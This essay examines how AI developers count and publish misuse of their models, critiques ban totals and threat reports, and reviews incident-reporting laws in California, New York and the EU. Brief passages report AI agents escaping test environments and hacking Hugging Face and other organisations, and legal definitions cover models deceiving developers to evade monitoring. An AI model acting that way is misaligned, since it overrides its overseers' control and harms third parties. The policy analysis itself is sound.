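Suppose a developer has 10 million users and one in 1,000 misuses the model (all the numbers in this example are invented). That makes 10,000 offenders. The developer catches 20% of them, so it bans 2,000 accounts. Over the next six months it improves its classifiers and catches 40%. Just as many people misuse the model as before, but the developer now bans 4,000. Two other changes would have produced the same total:

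| Invented scenario | Users | Share who misuse the model | Share caught | Bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 million | 0.1% | 20% | 2,000 |
| Detection improves | 10 million | 0.1% | 40% | 4,000 |
| The number of users doubles | 20 million | 0.1% | 20% | 4,000 |
| Misuse becomes twice as common | 10 million | 0.2% | 20% | 4,000 |

Someone who sees only the number of bans can't tell which of these happened. Bans could double while misuse fell by half, if the developer went from catching 20% of offenders to catching 80%. If it published ten case studies in each period, a reader who counted cases would see no change.

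### The totals that developers publish

OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024, when it began publishing threat reports, and October 2025. Its October 2026 count of 30 covers only covert influence operations. Both numbers depend on what OpenAI chose to write about, and a network can be a few accounts or a large criminal group.

OpenAI also estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it for scams, but it gave no figures for either group. It probably misses more of the scammers' uses, because scammers have reason to hide what they are doing, while people checking a message usually say so. For example, if OpenAI had counted 300,000 checks and 100,000 scam uses but had missed half of the scam uses, the true ratio would be 1.5 to one.

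On its Transparency Hub, a set of web pages about its practices, Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans. It reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 690,000 for the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), 1.45 million for the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026), and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned bans as a share of appeals |
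|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Anthropic gives neither the reasons for its bans nor a total number of users, so the eightfold increase in bans in early 2026 does not show that misuse of Claude rose by as much. The increase could come from more customers, better detection or a campaign against fake sign-ups.

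The grounds for a ban may have changed too. In August 2025, Anthropic mentioned only violations of its Usage Policy, which sets out what people may not do with Claude. By January 2026, it also mentioned violations of its terms of service and its rules on which countries it serves. The total may therefore include people banned only for using Claude from a country Anthropic doesn't serve, although Anthropic may already have been banning people on these grounds before the wording changed.

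Counting accounts is also different from counting people, since some operators had dozens or even thousands of accounts. Anthropic's study of hackers covered only 832 accounts from a period in which the company banned well over a million.

The rise in successful appeals suggests that Anthropic banned more people by mistake, or that it became more willing to reverse its decisions. But Anthropic received only about one appeal for every 29 bans in early 2026, so there could be many mistaken bans that nobody appealed.

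Anthropic also publishes some figures because of EU law. Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers content moderation from May to December 2025, but only for the Claude.ai features that fall under that law, so a researcher couldn't use it to calculate a misuse rate for all of Claude's users.

### Child sexual abuse material

Developers' most consistent published figures are on child sexual abuse material. They report this material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US organisation that reviews the reports and sends them to law enforcement. Anthropic uses hash-matching to find it, which means that software compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded image with those of known abuse images. This requires much less judgement than deciding whether a political post belongs to an influence operation.

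Even these figures are hard to compare over time. For the first half of 2025, Anthropic described using only hash-matching and reported 613 pieces of content. By the second half, it was also using classifiers, which can find images not yet catalogued, and it reported 5,005 pieces. In the first half of 2026, it submitted 15,079 reports.

Better detection does not seem to explain most of the increase, since only 2,018 of the 2026 reports came from the classifier for new material, while 12,614 came from hash-matching. Hash-matching alone produced about 20 times as many reports as the 613 pieces of content it had found a year earlier, though the comparison is rough because Anthropic had switched from counting pieces of content to counting reports. More users, more uploaded images or wider use of hash-matching could all have contributed.

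OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC for the first half of 2026, more than eight times Anthropic's number, but gives no total for banned accounts. The two companies have different products and numbers of users, so these figures don't show that ChatGPT's users are eight times as likely to upload child sexual abuse material. OpenAI also says that it may submit several reports about the same user or piece of content, and that the total includes supplemental reports.

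### What reviews of the industry found

Partnership on AI has looked for better figures across the industry. For Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), published in April, Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. They wanted to know how well 13 providers document the effects of their models after release. Smith (2026), in *Report on foundation model impacts released*, lists the providers, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and notes that the reviewers assessed 19 specific activities. They grouped these into four practices and rated the progress of the leading providers separately from that of the rest:

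| Practice | Leaders | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Share usage information, such as what people use a model for and where | Significant | Limited or moderate |
| Enable and share research on effects on society, such as jobs and the environment | Moderate | Moderate |
| Report incidents and disclose policy violations | Moderate | Limited |
| Share user feedback | Moderate | Moderate |

(Partnership on AI's summary gives two different ratings for how well the rest share usage information.)

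According to the review, the public now knows more than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but the prevalence of misuse "remains unknown" except for child sexual abuse material. Even there, the prevalence is unclear, because the figures from Anthropic and OpenAI are totals and don't show what share of users or conversations was involved. The review also relied on public documents, so a developer may have better estimates that it hasn't published.

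Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result with a different method in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. They scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what each company discloses. The average score fell from 58 to about 40 in a year, though the researchers had also made some questions stricter.

One question is whether a company publishes statistics on how often it enforces its acceptable use policy. Anthropic was the only company to get full marks on all five questions about these policies. OpenAI disclosed less about its enforcement process than it had in 2024, when it described how reviewers and automated systems worked together to find misuse.

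Wan and colleagues also found that no company provides detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model. So even the company that scored best for disclosing enforcement has published its number of bans but not the number of users needed to calculate a ban rate.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) shows how few companies publish misuse reports. Based on evidence up to early June, it lists regular reports from Anthropic and OpenAI, one from Google (published in January 2025), and none about the AI models of Meta, xAI or Mistral. Chinese rules require DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud to report misuse to the authorities, but the index lists no public reports from them either. The situation was similar in 2025, when the institute noted that Meta regularly reported on influence operations on its social media platforms but not on misuse of its AI models.

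These differences distort any count of published cases. ChatGPT and Claude will look like the models that criminals prefer, because their developers publish the most cases. A developer that never looked for misuse would have no cases to publish, so its models would appear not to be misused.

Counting incidents from news coverage and other public sources doesn't show how common misuse is either. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, finds that documented AI incidents are increasing. This could reflect more harm, more use of AI or more attentive reporters.

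### Misuse that developers can't see

A developer's figures are also incomplete when threat actors use several companies' models. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an influence operation Anthropic had exposed was linked to the same actor as "A2Z", an operation OpenAI had disrupted the year before. Adding the two companies' totals would count that actor twice. An actor who splits harmless-looking tasks between companies may not appear in either total.

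OpenAI also banned Chinese-language accounts that had used ChatGPT to write phishing emails, which are meant to trick people into handing over passwords or other information. The users had researched how to automate more of this work with DeepSeek's model, but OpenAI couldn't confirm whether they went on to do it.

Developers that sell mainly to other businesses may know little about who ends up using their models. Wan and colleagues report that two such companies, IBM and Writer, lack information from their customers about how much people use the models and for what.

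Developers are least able to detect misuse when they publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model. People can then run the model on their own computers, where the developer cannot read their prompts or ban their accounts. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI released this way in August 2022. The company could not realistically enforce the model's terms of use, and users could easily switch off its filter for sexual images. People were soon using versions of the model to make sexual images of real people without their consent. OpenAI had kept its image generator, DALL-E 2, on its servers, and the researchers know of no evidence that anyone used it for this purpose on a large scale.

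Kamachee and colleagues then studied video generators, which had no central records to consult. They identified ten popular families of downloadable models and explored more than 50 websites, apps and chat groups, most of which offered no way to count models or videos. They settled on six Reddit communities, the model-sharing site Civitai and a site that archives Civitai material, and counted how often each model appeared in search results there for sexual and non-sexual content.

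Alibaba's Wan 2.x and Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion together accounted for about 86% of the search results in the three sexual communities on Reddit, compared with 40% in the other three. On Civitai and the archive site, Wan 2.x alone made up 62% of the results for sexual models.

The study is good evidence that a few downloadable models dominate this use, but it doesn't show how much abuse occurs. The percentages compare the ten families only with one another, and a search result may be a discussion rather than a video. The researchers also had to assume that the models people use for sexual videos in general are the ones they use for videos of real people who haven't consented. That assumption seems reasonable, but the same method wouldn't work for fraud or propaganda, because the people who make them don't gather in public communities and label their work.

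Kamachee and colleagues also cite NCMEC figures showing that reports involving generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. More thorough reporting may explain part of this rise, but much of it is probably real, because it is so large and the new tools made such images much easier to produce.

### How a developer could measure prevalence

A developer that runs its own service could estimate the rate of misuse much more accurately than published cases allow. It would first decide what counts as misuse and whether to count conversations, accounts or people. Then it would draw a random sample from all its traffic, because the conversations its systems have already flagged leave out any misuse those systems missed.

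Developers could report how common misuse is without exposing anyone's conversations to outsiders. Partnership on AI concludes that providers that host their own services can track how and why people use their models without compromising privacy. Anthropic has published findings from one million consumer conversations, although Wan and colleagues discuss them as information about general use, not misuse. To measure misuse, Anthropic could run its classifiers on a random sample of conversations and publish only the totals, the kind of aggregation Nicholas discussed.

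Misuse is probably rare and classifiers make mistakes, so most of the conversations a classifier flags may not be misuse. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 conversations in a sample of one million involve misuse. A classifier that catches 90% of the misuse and wrongly flags 1% of everything else would flag 90 conversations correctly and 9,999 by mistake, so more than 99% of its flags would be wrong.

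The developer can correct for this if it knows how often the classifier errs:

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

With the right error rates, this gives the correct figure, 0.01%. But if the developer believed the false-alarm rate was 0.9% instead of 1%, it would get about 0.12%, which is 12 times the true figure. To avoid such errors, people would have to read some of the flagged conversations, and the privacy problem would return. A small team could do this in the kind of clean room Nicholas describes, with names removed.

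Finding out how much the classifier misses would be even harder. Only ten of the 100 cases in this example would go unflagged, and reviewers could read thousands of ordinary conversations without finding one. The developer could instead have testers imitate known threat actors and see how many it catches. It could also check how many of the actors named in tips from other companies it had already banned. If it had banned 30 of 100, its detection rate for actors of that kind might be around 30%. Neither test would reveal much about methods that nobody has discovered.

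Some misuse can't be recognised from a conversation, as with the Kenyan posts about electricity prices. To spot it, investigators would have to look at the whole account and at what the user did elsewhere, which is slower and more intrusive. A sample of conversations would therefore probably give only a minimum estimate of how common influence operations are.

Sampling also works poorly for very rare misuse. If one conversation in a million involved a serious attempt to make a biological weapon, a random sample of a million would have a 37% chance of containing none. Investigators who search for such attempts directly would learn more from a single case than from the sample. Nobody can draw such a sample for models that people run on their own computers.

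For common misuse such as spam and simple scams, though, a regular estimate seems feasible. The developer would need to publish its definition of misuse, the sample size and the classifier's error rates, and let an outside reviewer check some of the labels. Whenever it improved its classifier, it could run the old and new versions on the same sample. In the example where bans doubled from 2,000 to 4,000, the old version would have found the same amount of misuse in both periods, showing readers that only detection had changed.

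## Whether disclosure can be left to developers

OpenAI and Anthropic publish threat reports voluntarily, and either could stop at any time. Their reasons for publishing therefore matter, as does what the law would still require them to disclose if they stopped.

### "Data Center Bandwagon" and "Tech and Tariffs"

In June 2026, OpenAI reported on two covert campaigns, one of them against the construction of data centres. OpenAI needs data centres to run its models, so the report raised an obvious question about its motives. OpenAI thought both campaigns had probably originated in China. The users wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese. They connected through VPNs because OpenAI doesn't allow access from China.

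The people behind "Data Center Bandwagon" were probably the social media team of a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. They posed as Americans from various backgrounds. In one case, they took a regional newspaper's report on an auction in which a power grid operator buys generating capacity, and asked ChatGPT for comic strips about the prices. The message was that data centres and AI were driving up electricity demand and that ordinary households would pay for it. Accounts on X that appeared to be fake posted comments and images alongside links to genuine news stories.

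The same users also targeted Chinese people overseas. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on Li Ying, a dissident known as "Teacher Li". The users also had it write messages in which invented Chinese immigrants asked a former Chinese police officer in the US to speak out about American policy failures, which OpenAI thought was a new tactic. They asked for code to automate logins on several social media platforms. ChatGPT also edited their work reports, one of which explained how to keep Facebook accounts going by using everyday personas, backup accounts and paid advertising.

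"Tech and Tariffs" produced short comments and cartoons that criticised American tariffs and technology policy. The users told ChatGPT to draw President Trump and leave out China's leader, Xi Jinping. They used terms associated with China's police system, and one user described the accounts they operated as a "water army", a Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform with comments. OpenAI could not establish which organisation the users belonged to.

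From late 2025, a set of X accounts targeted OpenAI itself by falsely claiming that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI didn't find any text from its models in these posts, but it thought the accounts were probably part of the "Tech and Tariffs" network because they kept reposting the network's material. Accounts from both groups also once quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours of each other. At least part of this evidence is public, so another investigator could check it.

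Neither campaign attracted much attention. OpenAI put "Tech and Tariffs" in Category One of the Breakout Scale. CyberScoop reports that one campaign was rated Category One and the other Category Two, so "Data Center Bandwagon" was presumably in Category Two, which would fit a campaign that posted on several platforms without any breakout. *OpenAI Suspects China-Linked Campaign Tried to Sway Data Center Debate* (2026) quotes the company as describing the data center campaign as "small scale" and reports that it also called the campaign short.

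### OpenAI's stake in the subject

Local opposition had become a serious obstacle to building data centres in the United States. The Next Web's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026) cites an estimate that this opposition blocked or delayed projects worth more than $150 billion in potential investment in 2025. The article calls the timing of OpenAI's report "convenient for OpenAI", which was pushing hard for more construction. CyberScoop also notes that OpenAI is not a neutral party.

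Some politicians and investors already believed that China was behind the opposition to data centres. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026), an NPR story, reports that Interior Secretary Doug Burgum blamed "foreign-sourced dark money" for part of it. Kevin O'Leary, a television personality investing in an enormous data centre in Utah, accused two local organisations of working for the Chinese government. Both denied it, and NPR found that one had revenue of only about $200,000 in 2024. Darren Linvill's group at Clemson University had looked for a coordinated Chinese effort and found little. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026), published five days before OpenAI's report, reports that critics thought the industry was using China as a "bogeyman" to distract from genuine local opposition.

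OpenAI did not endorse the theory. Ben Nimmo told reporters that the debate predated the campaign and that he saw no sign the operators had succeeded. A company that wanted to blame China for the opposition could have left out these remarks and the low ratings. OpenAI has also written up many other operations that reached almost nobody, so publishing this one was not unusual.

Still, the report includes some of OpenAI's own policy argument. It calls AI infrastructure "a foundation of US technological leadership", which is irrelevant to who ran the accounts. Readers also can't tell whether OpenAI would have published a separate report on two such small campaigns if their subject had been unrelated to AI.

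Five days later, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national security think tank, used the findings less carefully in *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026), which called for sanctions on Chinese influence contractors and suggested tighter export controls. OpenAI had written that the targeting was significant "not because the operation appears to have shifted public opinion", but because it showed operators testing narratives against AI infrastructure. FDD quoted only the second half of this sentence and didn't mention that the posts had drawn little engagement.

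In *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026) expected the findings to fuel claims of foreign meddling. X's announcement that it had found 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts had much the same effect, although X published far less detail. More people have probably heard of "Data Center Bandwagon" from the news than saw its cartoons.

### Marketing, lobbying and admitted failures

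Many security professionals dismiss AI developers' threat reports as advertising. The research firm Forrester partly agrees. Its *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem* says of the reports that "it is marketing, and we can't forget that". Businesses hesitate to buy AI products they don't trust, and a case study shows them that the developer detected an attacker, stopped the activity and improved its safeguards. Forrester thinks the reports also help show policymakers that developers can regulate themselves.

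Forrester considers it a mistake to dismiss AI developers' disclosures about misuse, because only AI providers can see how attackers use their models. It also points out that security companies usually reveal their own breaches only when forced to. AI developers, by comparison, volunteer a good deal of unflattering information.

OpenAI's June report supports this. ChatGPT refused to attack Li Ying but helped write the posts about data centres. Users of the "Tech and Tariffs" accounts generated batches of Chinese comments and articles, some of which spread anti-Jewish tropes. When they asked it to design a system for monitoring people's posts, the model gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but no ideas for collecting it. An outsider could not have discovered any of this, and a report written for publicity would probably have left out the tropes.

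These admissions are limited, because every case study ends with the developer banning the accounts. The most embarrassing failures would be operations that the developer never noticed, or noticed only after a journalist or a competitor had found them. A developer can therefore describe each case honestly and still make its overall record look better than it is.

Readers could judge the selection better if developers listed every operation they disrupted, with its subject, date and rating, and marked the ones they had written up in full. Readers could then see, for example, whether OpenAI gave more attention to campaigns that threatened its own business.

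### The dismissals at OpenAI

How much outsiders learn also depends on what a developer's staff may tell them. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported on October 1, 2026, that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. A week later, the researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, denied in an open letter that they had mishandled sensitive information.

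ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives both accounts. OpenAI said, without going into detail, that an investigation had found the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Korbak said OpenAI had told him he was dismissed because of how he communicated with METR, the non-profit evaluator, but that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.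 He believed OpenAI had put its near-term corporate interests ahead of safety. The researchers also feared that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

Outsiders can't judge who is right without seeing what the researchers sent and knowing which rules applied to it. A company can have good reasons to punish an employee for passing on secrets, even to a trusted evaluator. The dismissals also don't show that OpenAI had excluded outside researchers. It had invited METR to investigate a serious failure, and METR published a detailed report on it in late August.

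They do show that a company can invite an evaluator in while its employees remain unsure what they may say. If a researcher whose work includes talking to METR can lose his job over how he did it, his colleagues have a reason to say less, even if OpenAI was right to dismiss him. The dispute wasn't about misuse by customers, but an outside reviewer of a misuse investigation would need candid answers from the investigators, who would face the same uncertainty.

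### What the law requires developers to report

California, New York and the European Union all require developers of the most powerful models to report certain incidents. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four things:

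- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is hurt as a result.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

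A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also either give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; escape its developer's or user's control; or carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight.

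The final text of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, defines an incident in the same way but gives developers less time to report it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in March 2026, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to report "serious incidents". These are incidents that lead directly or indirectly to a death; serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The EU's code of practice explains how developers can comply. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that the code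 applies only to developers that sign it, although the others still have to show that they comply with the Act.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers must report | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Serious incidents |
| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
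| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer knows of an incident or has reason to believe in one | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on severity |
| What the public learns | Anonymised, combined information in an annual report | Anonymised, combined information in an annual report | The Act doesn't require publication of incident reports |
| Timing | In force; first annual report due January 1, 2027 | In force from January 1, 2027; annual reports from 2028 | The AI Office has had enforcement powers since August 2, 2026 |

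In both states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public can report incidents too, but can't use public-records laws to read developers' reports. The California Legislature justified this secrecy by finding that the reports could contain information that would threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident.

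The two states require more public disclosure about testing. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Californians therefore have a legal right to read a summary of what a developer learned from its own tests, but no legal right to read the report of an actual disaster.

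SB 53 also protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. The clause does not cover reports to outside evaluators such as METR, so it would offer little protection to a researcher who had told METR more than the company wanted. California's older whistleblower law still applies, but it mainly covers reports to public bodies and to people inside the company.

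*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic after AI agents at both companies escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. The investigations could begin in December 2026. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the AI Act exempts research, and lawyers have disputed whether it covers these incidents.

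### Whether an ordinary influence operation counts

OpenAI would not have had to report "Data Center Bandwagon" under SB 53. Nobody stole a model's weights or lost control of ChatGPT, and the cartoons didn't hurt anyone. The users lied to OpenAI about where they were, but the fourth kind of incident covers only deception by the model. OpenAI would not have had to report the operation under New York's definition either.

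A successful campaign probably wouldn't have counted either. Suppose the operators had turned so many Americans against data centres that companies cancelled $2 billion of construction. A cancelled investment isn't obviously damage to property. Even if a court decided that it was, SB 53 lists three kinds of conduct, and using ChatGPT to write for a campaign that people planned isn't one of them.

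Most other cases in threat reports would also fall outside SB 53, which covers catastrophes, because the misuse developers have caught so far has mostly been harmful but much smaller. The "Date Bait" scammers stole money, but people ran the fraud and the sums were far below $1 billion. The Chinese espionage case that Anthropic reported comes closer, because Claude reportedly did 80 to 90% of the work. But people still made the main decisions, and Anthropic described no damage close to the required scale.

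The EU's definition is broader, since a single death or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations can be enough. An operation that used a model to keep an ethnic minority from voting in a European election might qualify as such a breach, although a developer could argue that the operators, not its model, had broken the law. "Data Center Bandwagon" is much less likely to qualify, because it was aimed at Americans and at Chinese dissidents abroad, and OpenAI saw almost no effect.

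The code of practice deals with influence operations at an earlier stage, by requiring signatories to assess the risk of harmful manipulation. A developer that signs must consider whether its model could deceive large numbers of people, but it doesn't have to tell the public when customers try to use the model that way.

### Whether European researchers can get chatbot data

The EU's Digital Services Act gives independent researchers another possible route to data. Researchers studying systemic risks in the EU can, if a national regulator approves them, request nonpublic data from "very large" online platforms and search engines, which are those the Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must also give qualifying researchers access to data that is already public.

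Chatbots don't fit these categories well. The law defines an online platform as a service that stores what its users provide and spreads it to the public at their request, but a chatbot usually answers one person in private. A chatbot's web search function fits the search engine category better. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, so that feature has enough users to qualify.

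The rules therefore cover only the parts of a chatbot that the Commission has designated. If it designated ChatGPT's search feature, for example, researchers could ask how the feature chooses news sources. They would have a weaker claim to the conversations in which someone asked for comic strips about electricity prices, because those have little to do with search.

A researcher who wanted to study "Data Center Bandwagon" would do better to ask X or Facebook for data, since the Commission designated both in 2023. But the researcher would still have to explain how posts aimed at American households related to risks in Europe. The platforms could supply the posts and account data, but not the prompts or the work reports, which exposed the operators.

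### Arguments for a duty to publish

When California's legislators passed SB 53, they acknowledged that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. They still made reporting compulsory because they found that not all developers provided information that was "consistent and sufficient". This argument is at least as strong for misuse. By mid-2026, the Future of Life Institute could find regular public reports on AI misuse from only two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI.

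A legal duty would also be fairer to those two developers, whose models can look more misused than the models of companies that publish nothing. Voluntary arrangements such as the Frontier Model Forum's confidential exchange don't correct this, because the public never sees what the members share.

Voluntary disclosure can also end abruptly. Twitter stopped adding to its public archive of influence operations in 2022, and no American law prevented this. An AI developer could just as easily cut back its threat reports after poor quarterly results or a lawsuit that quoted the reports.

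A duty to disclose under fixed criteria would also make developers' motives matter less. If OpenAI had to report every influence operation above a certain size within 60 days of banning the accounts, nobody could infer much about its motives from the timing of a report on data centres.

### Arguments against it

Some of the objections concern safety, because a report might reveal victims' names or how investigators found an operation. SB 53's rule for safety documents could also apply to misuse findings. It lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. They must then describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

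A harder objection to answer is that a duty to publish findings rewards developers for not looking for misuse. Suppose one developer has 40 investigators who uncover 30 operations in a year, and another has two investigators who uncover one. The first must write 30 reports, each of which could bring bad publicity. It could legally reduce both the work and the risk by assigning half its investigators to other tasks. Lawmakers could require developers to maintain a competent investigation team, but a regulator would find it difficult to tell whether a developer found few operations because there were few or because it made little effort to look.

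Somebody would also have to decide which misuse is worth publishing. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, so it couldn't write a case study about each. A threshold as high as SB 53's would leave out nearly everything in today's threat reports. A legal definition of "influence operation" could set a threshold in between, but it would have to distinguish a covert campaign from an ordinary advertising agency's work for a political client, which investigators sometimes find difficult.

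It would also give governments a say in which political speech is suspicious. This is worrying because a cabinet secretary has, on very little evidence, blamed foreign money for local opposition to data centres. American courts may object too. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A law that required AI developers to explain which of their users were propagandists could face the same problem.

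Compulsory reports might also be less informative. OpenAI's case studies are useful partly because the investigators make judgements such as "very likely" and describe odd details like the "water army". If a mistaken attribution could lead to a fine, lawyers would probably remove many of these judgements.

Most of these objections are much stronger against compulsory case studies than against compulsory figures. A law could require each large developer to publish, once or twice a year, how many influence operations, fraud networks and hacking groups it had disrupted, how it defined each category, how many people it employed to find them, and which cases it had described in public. These figures wouldn't show how common misuse is, and a developer could still choose not to look hard for it. But a company with hundreds of millions of users would have to disclose if it employed only two investigators.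 The figures wouldn't identify victims or reveal detection methods, and courts might accept a duty to publish them more readily than a duty to explain judgements about political speech.

Neither state is about to adopt such a rule. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates by January 1, 2027 to the SB 53 definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers, but it doesn't have to review the definition of an incident. New York's new office can recommend any change to the RAISE Act in its annual reports, the first of which is due in 2028.
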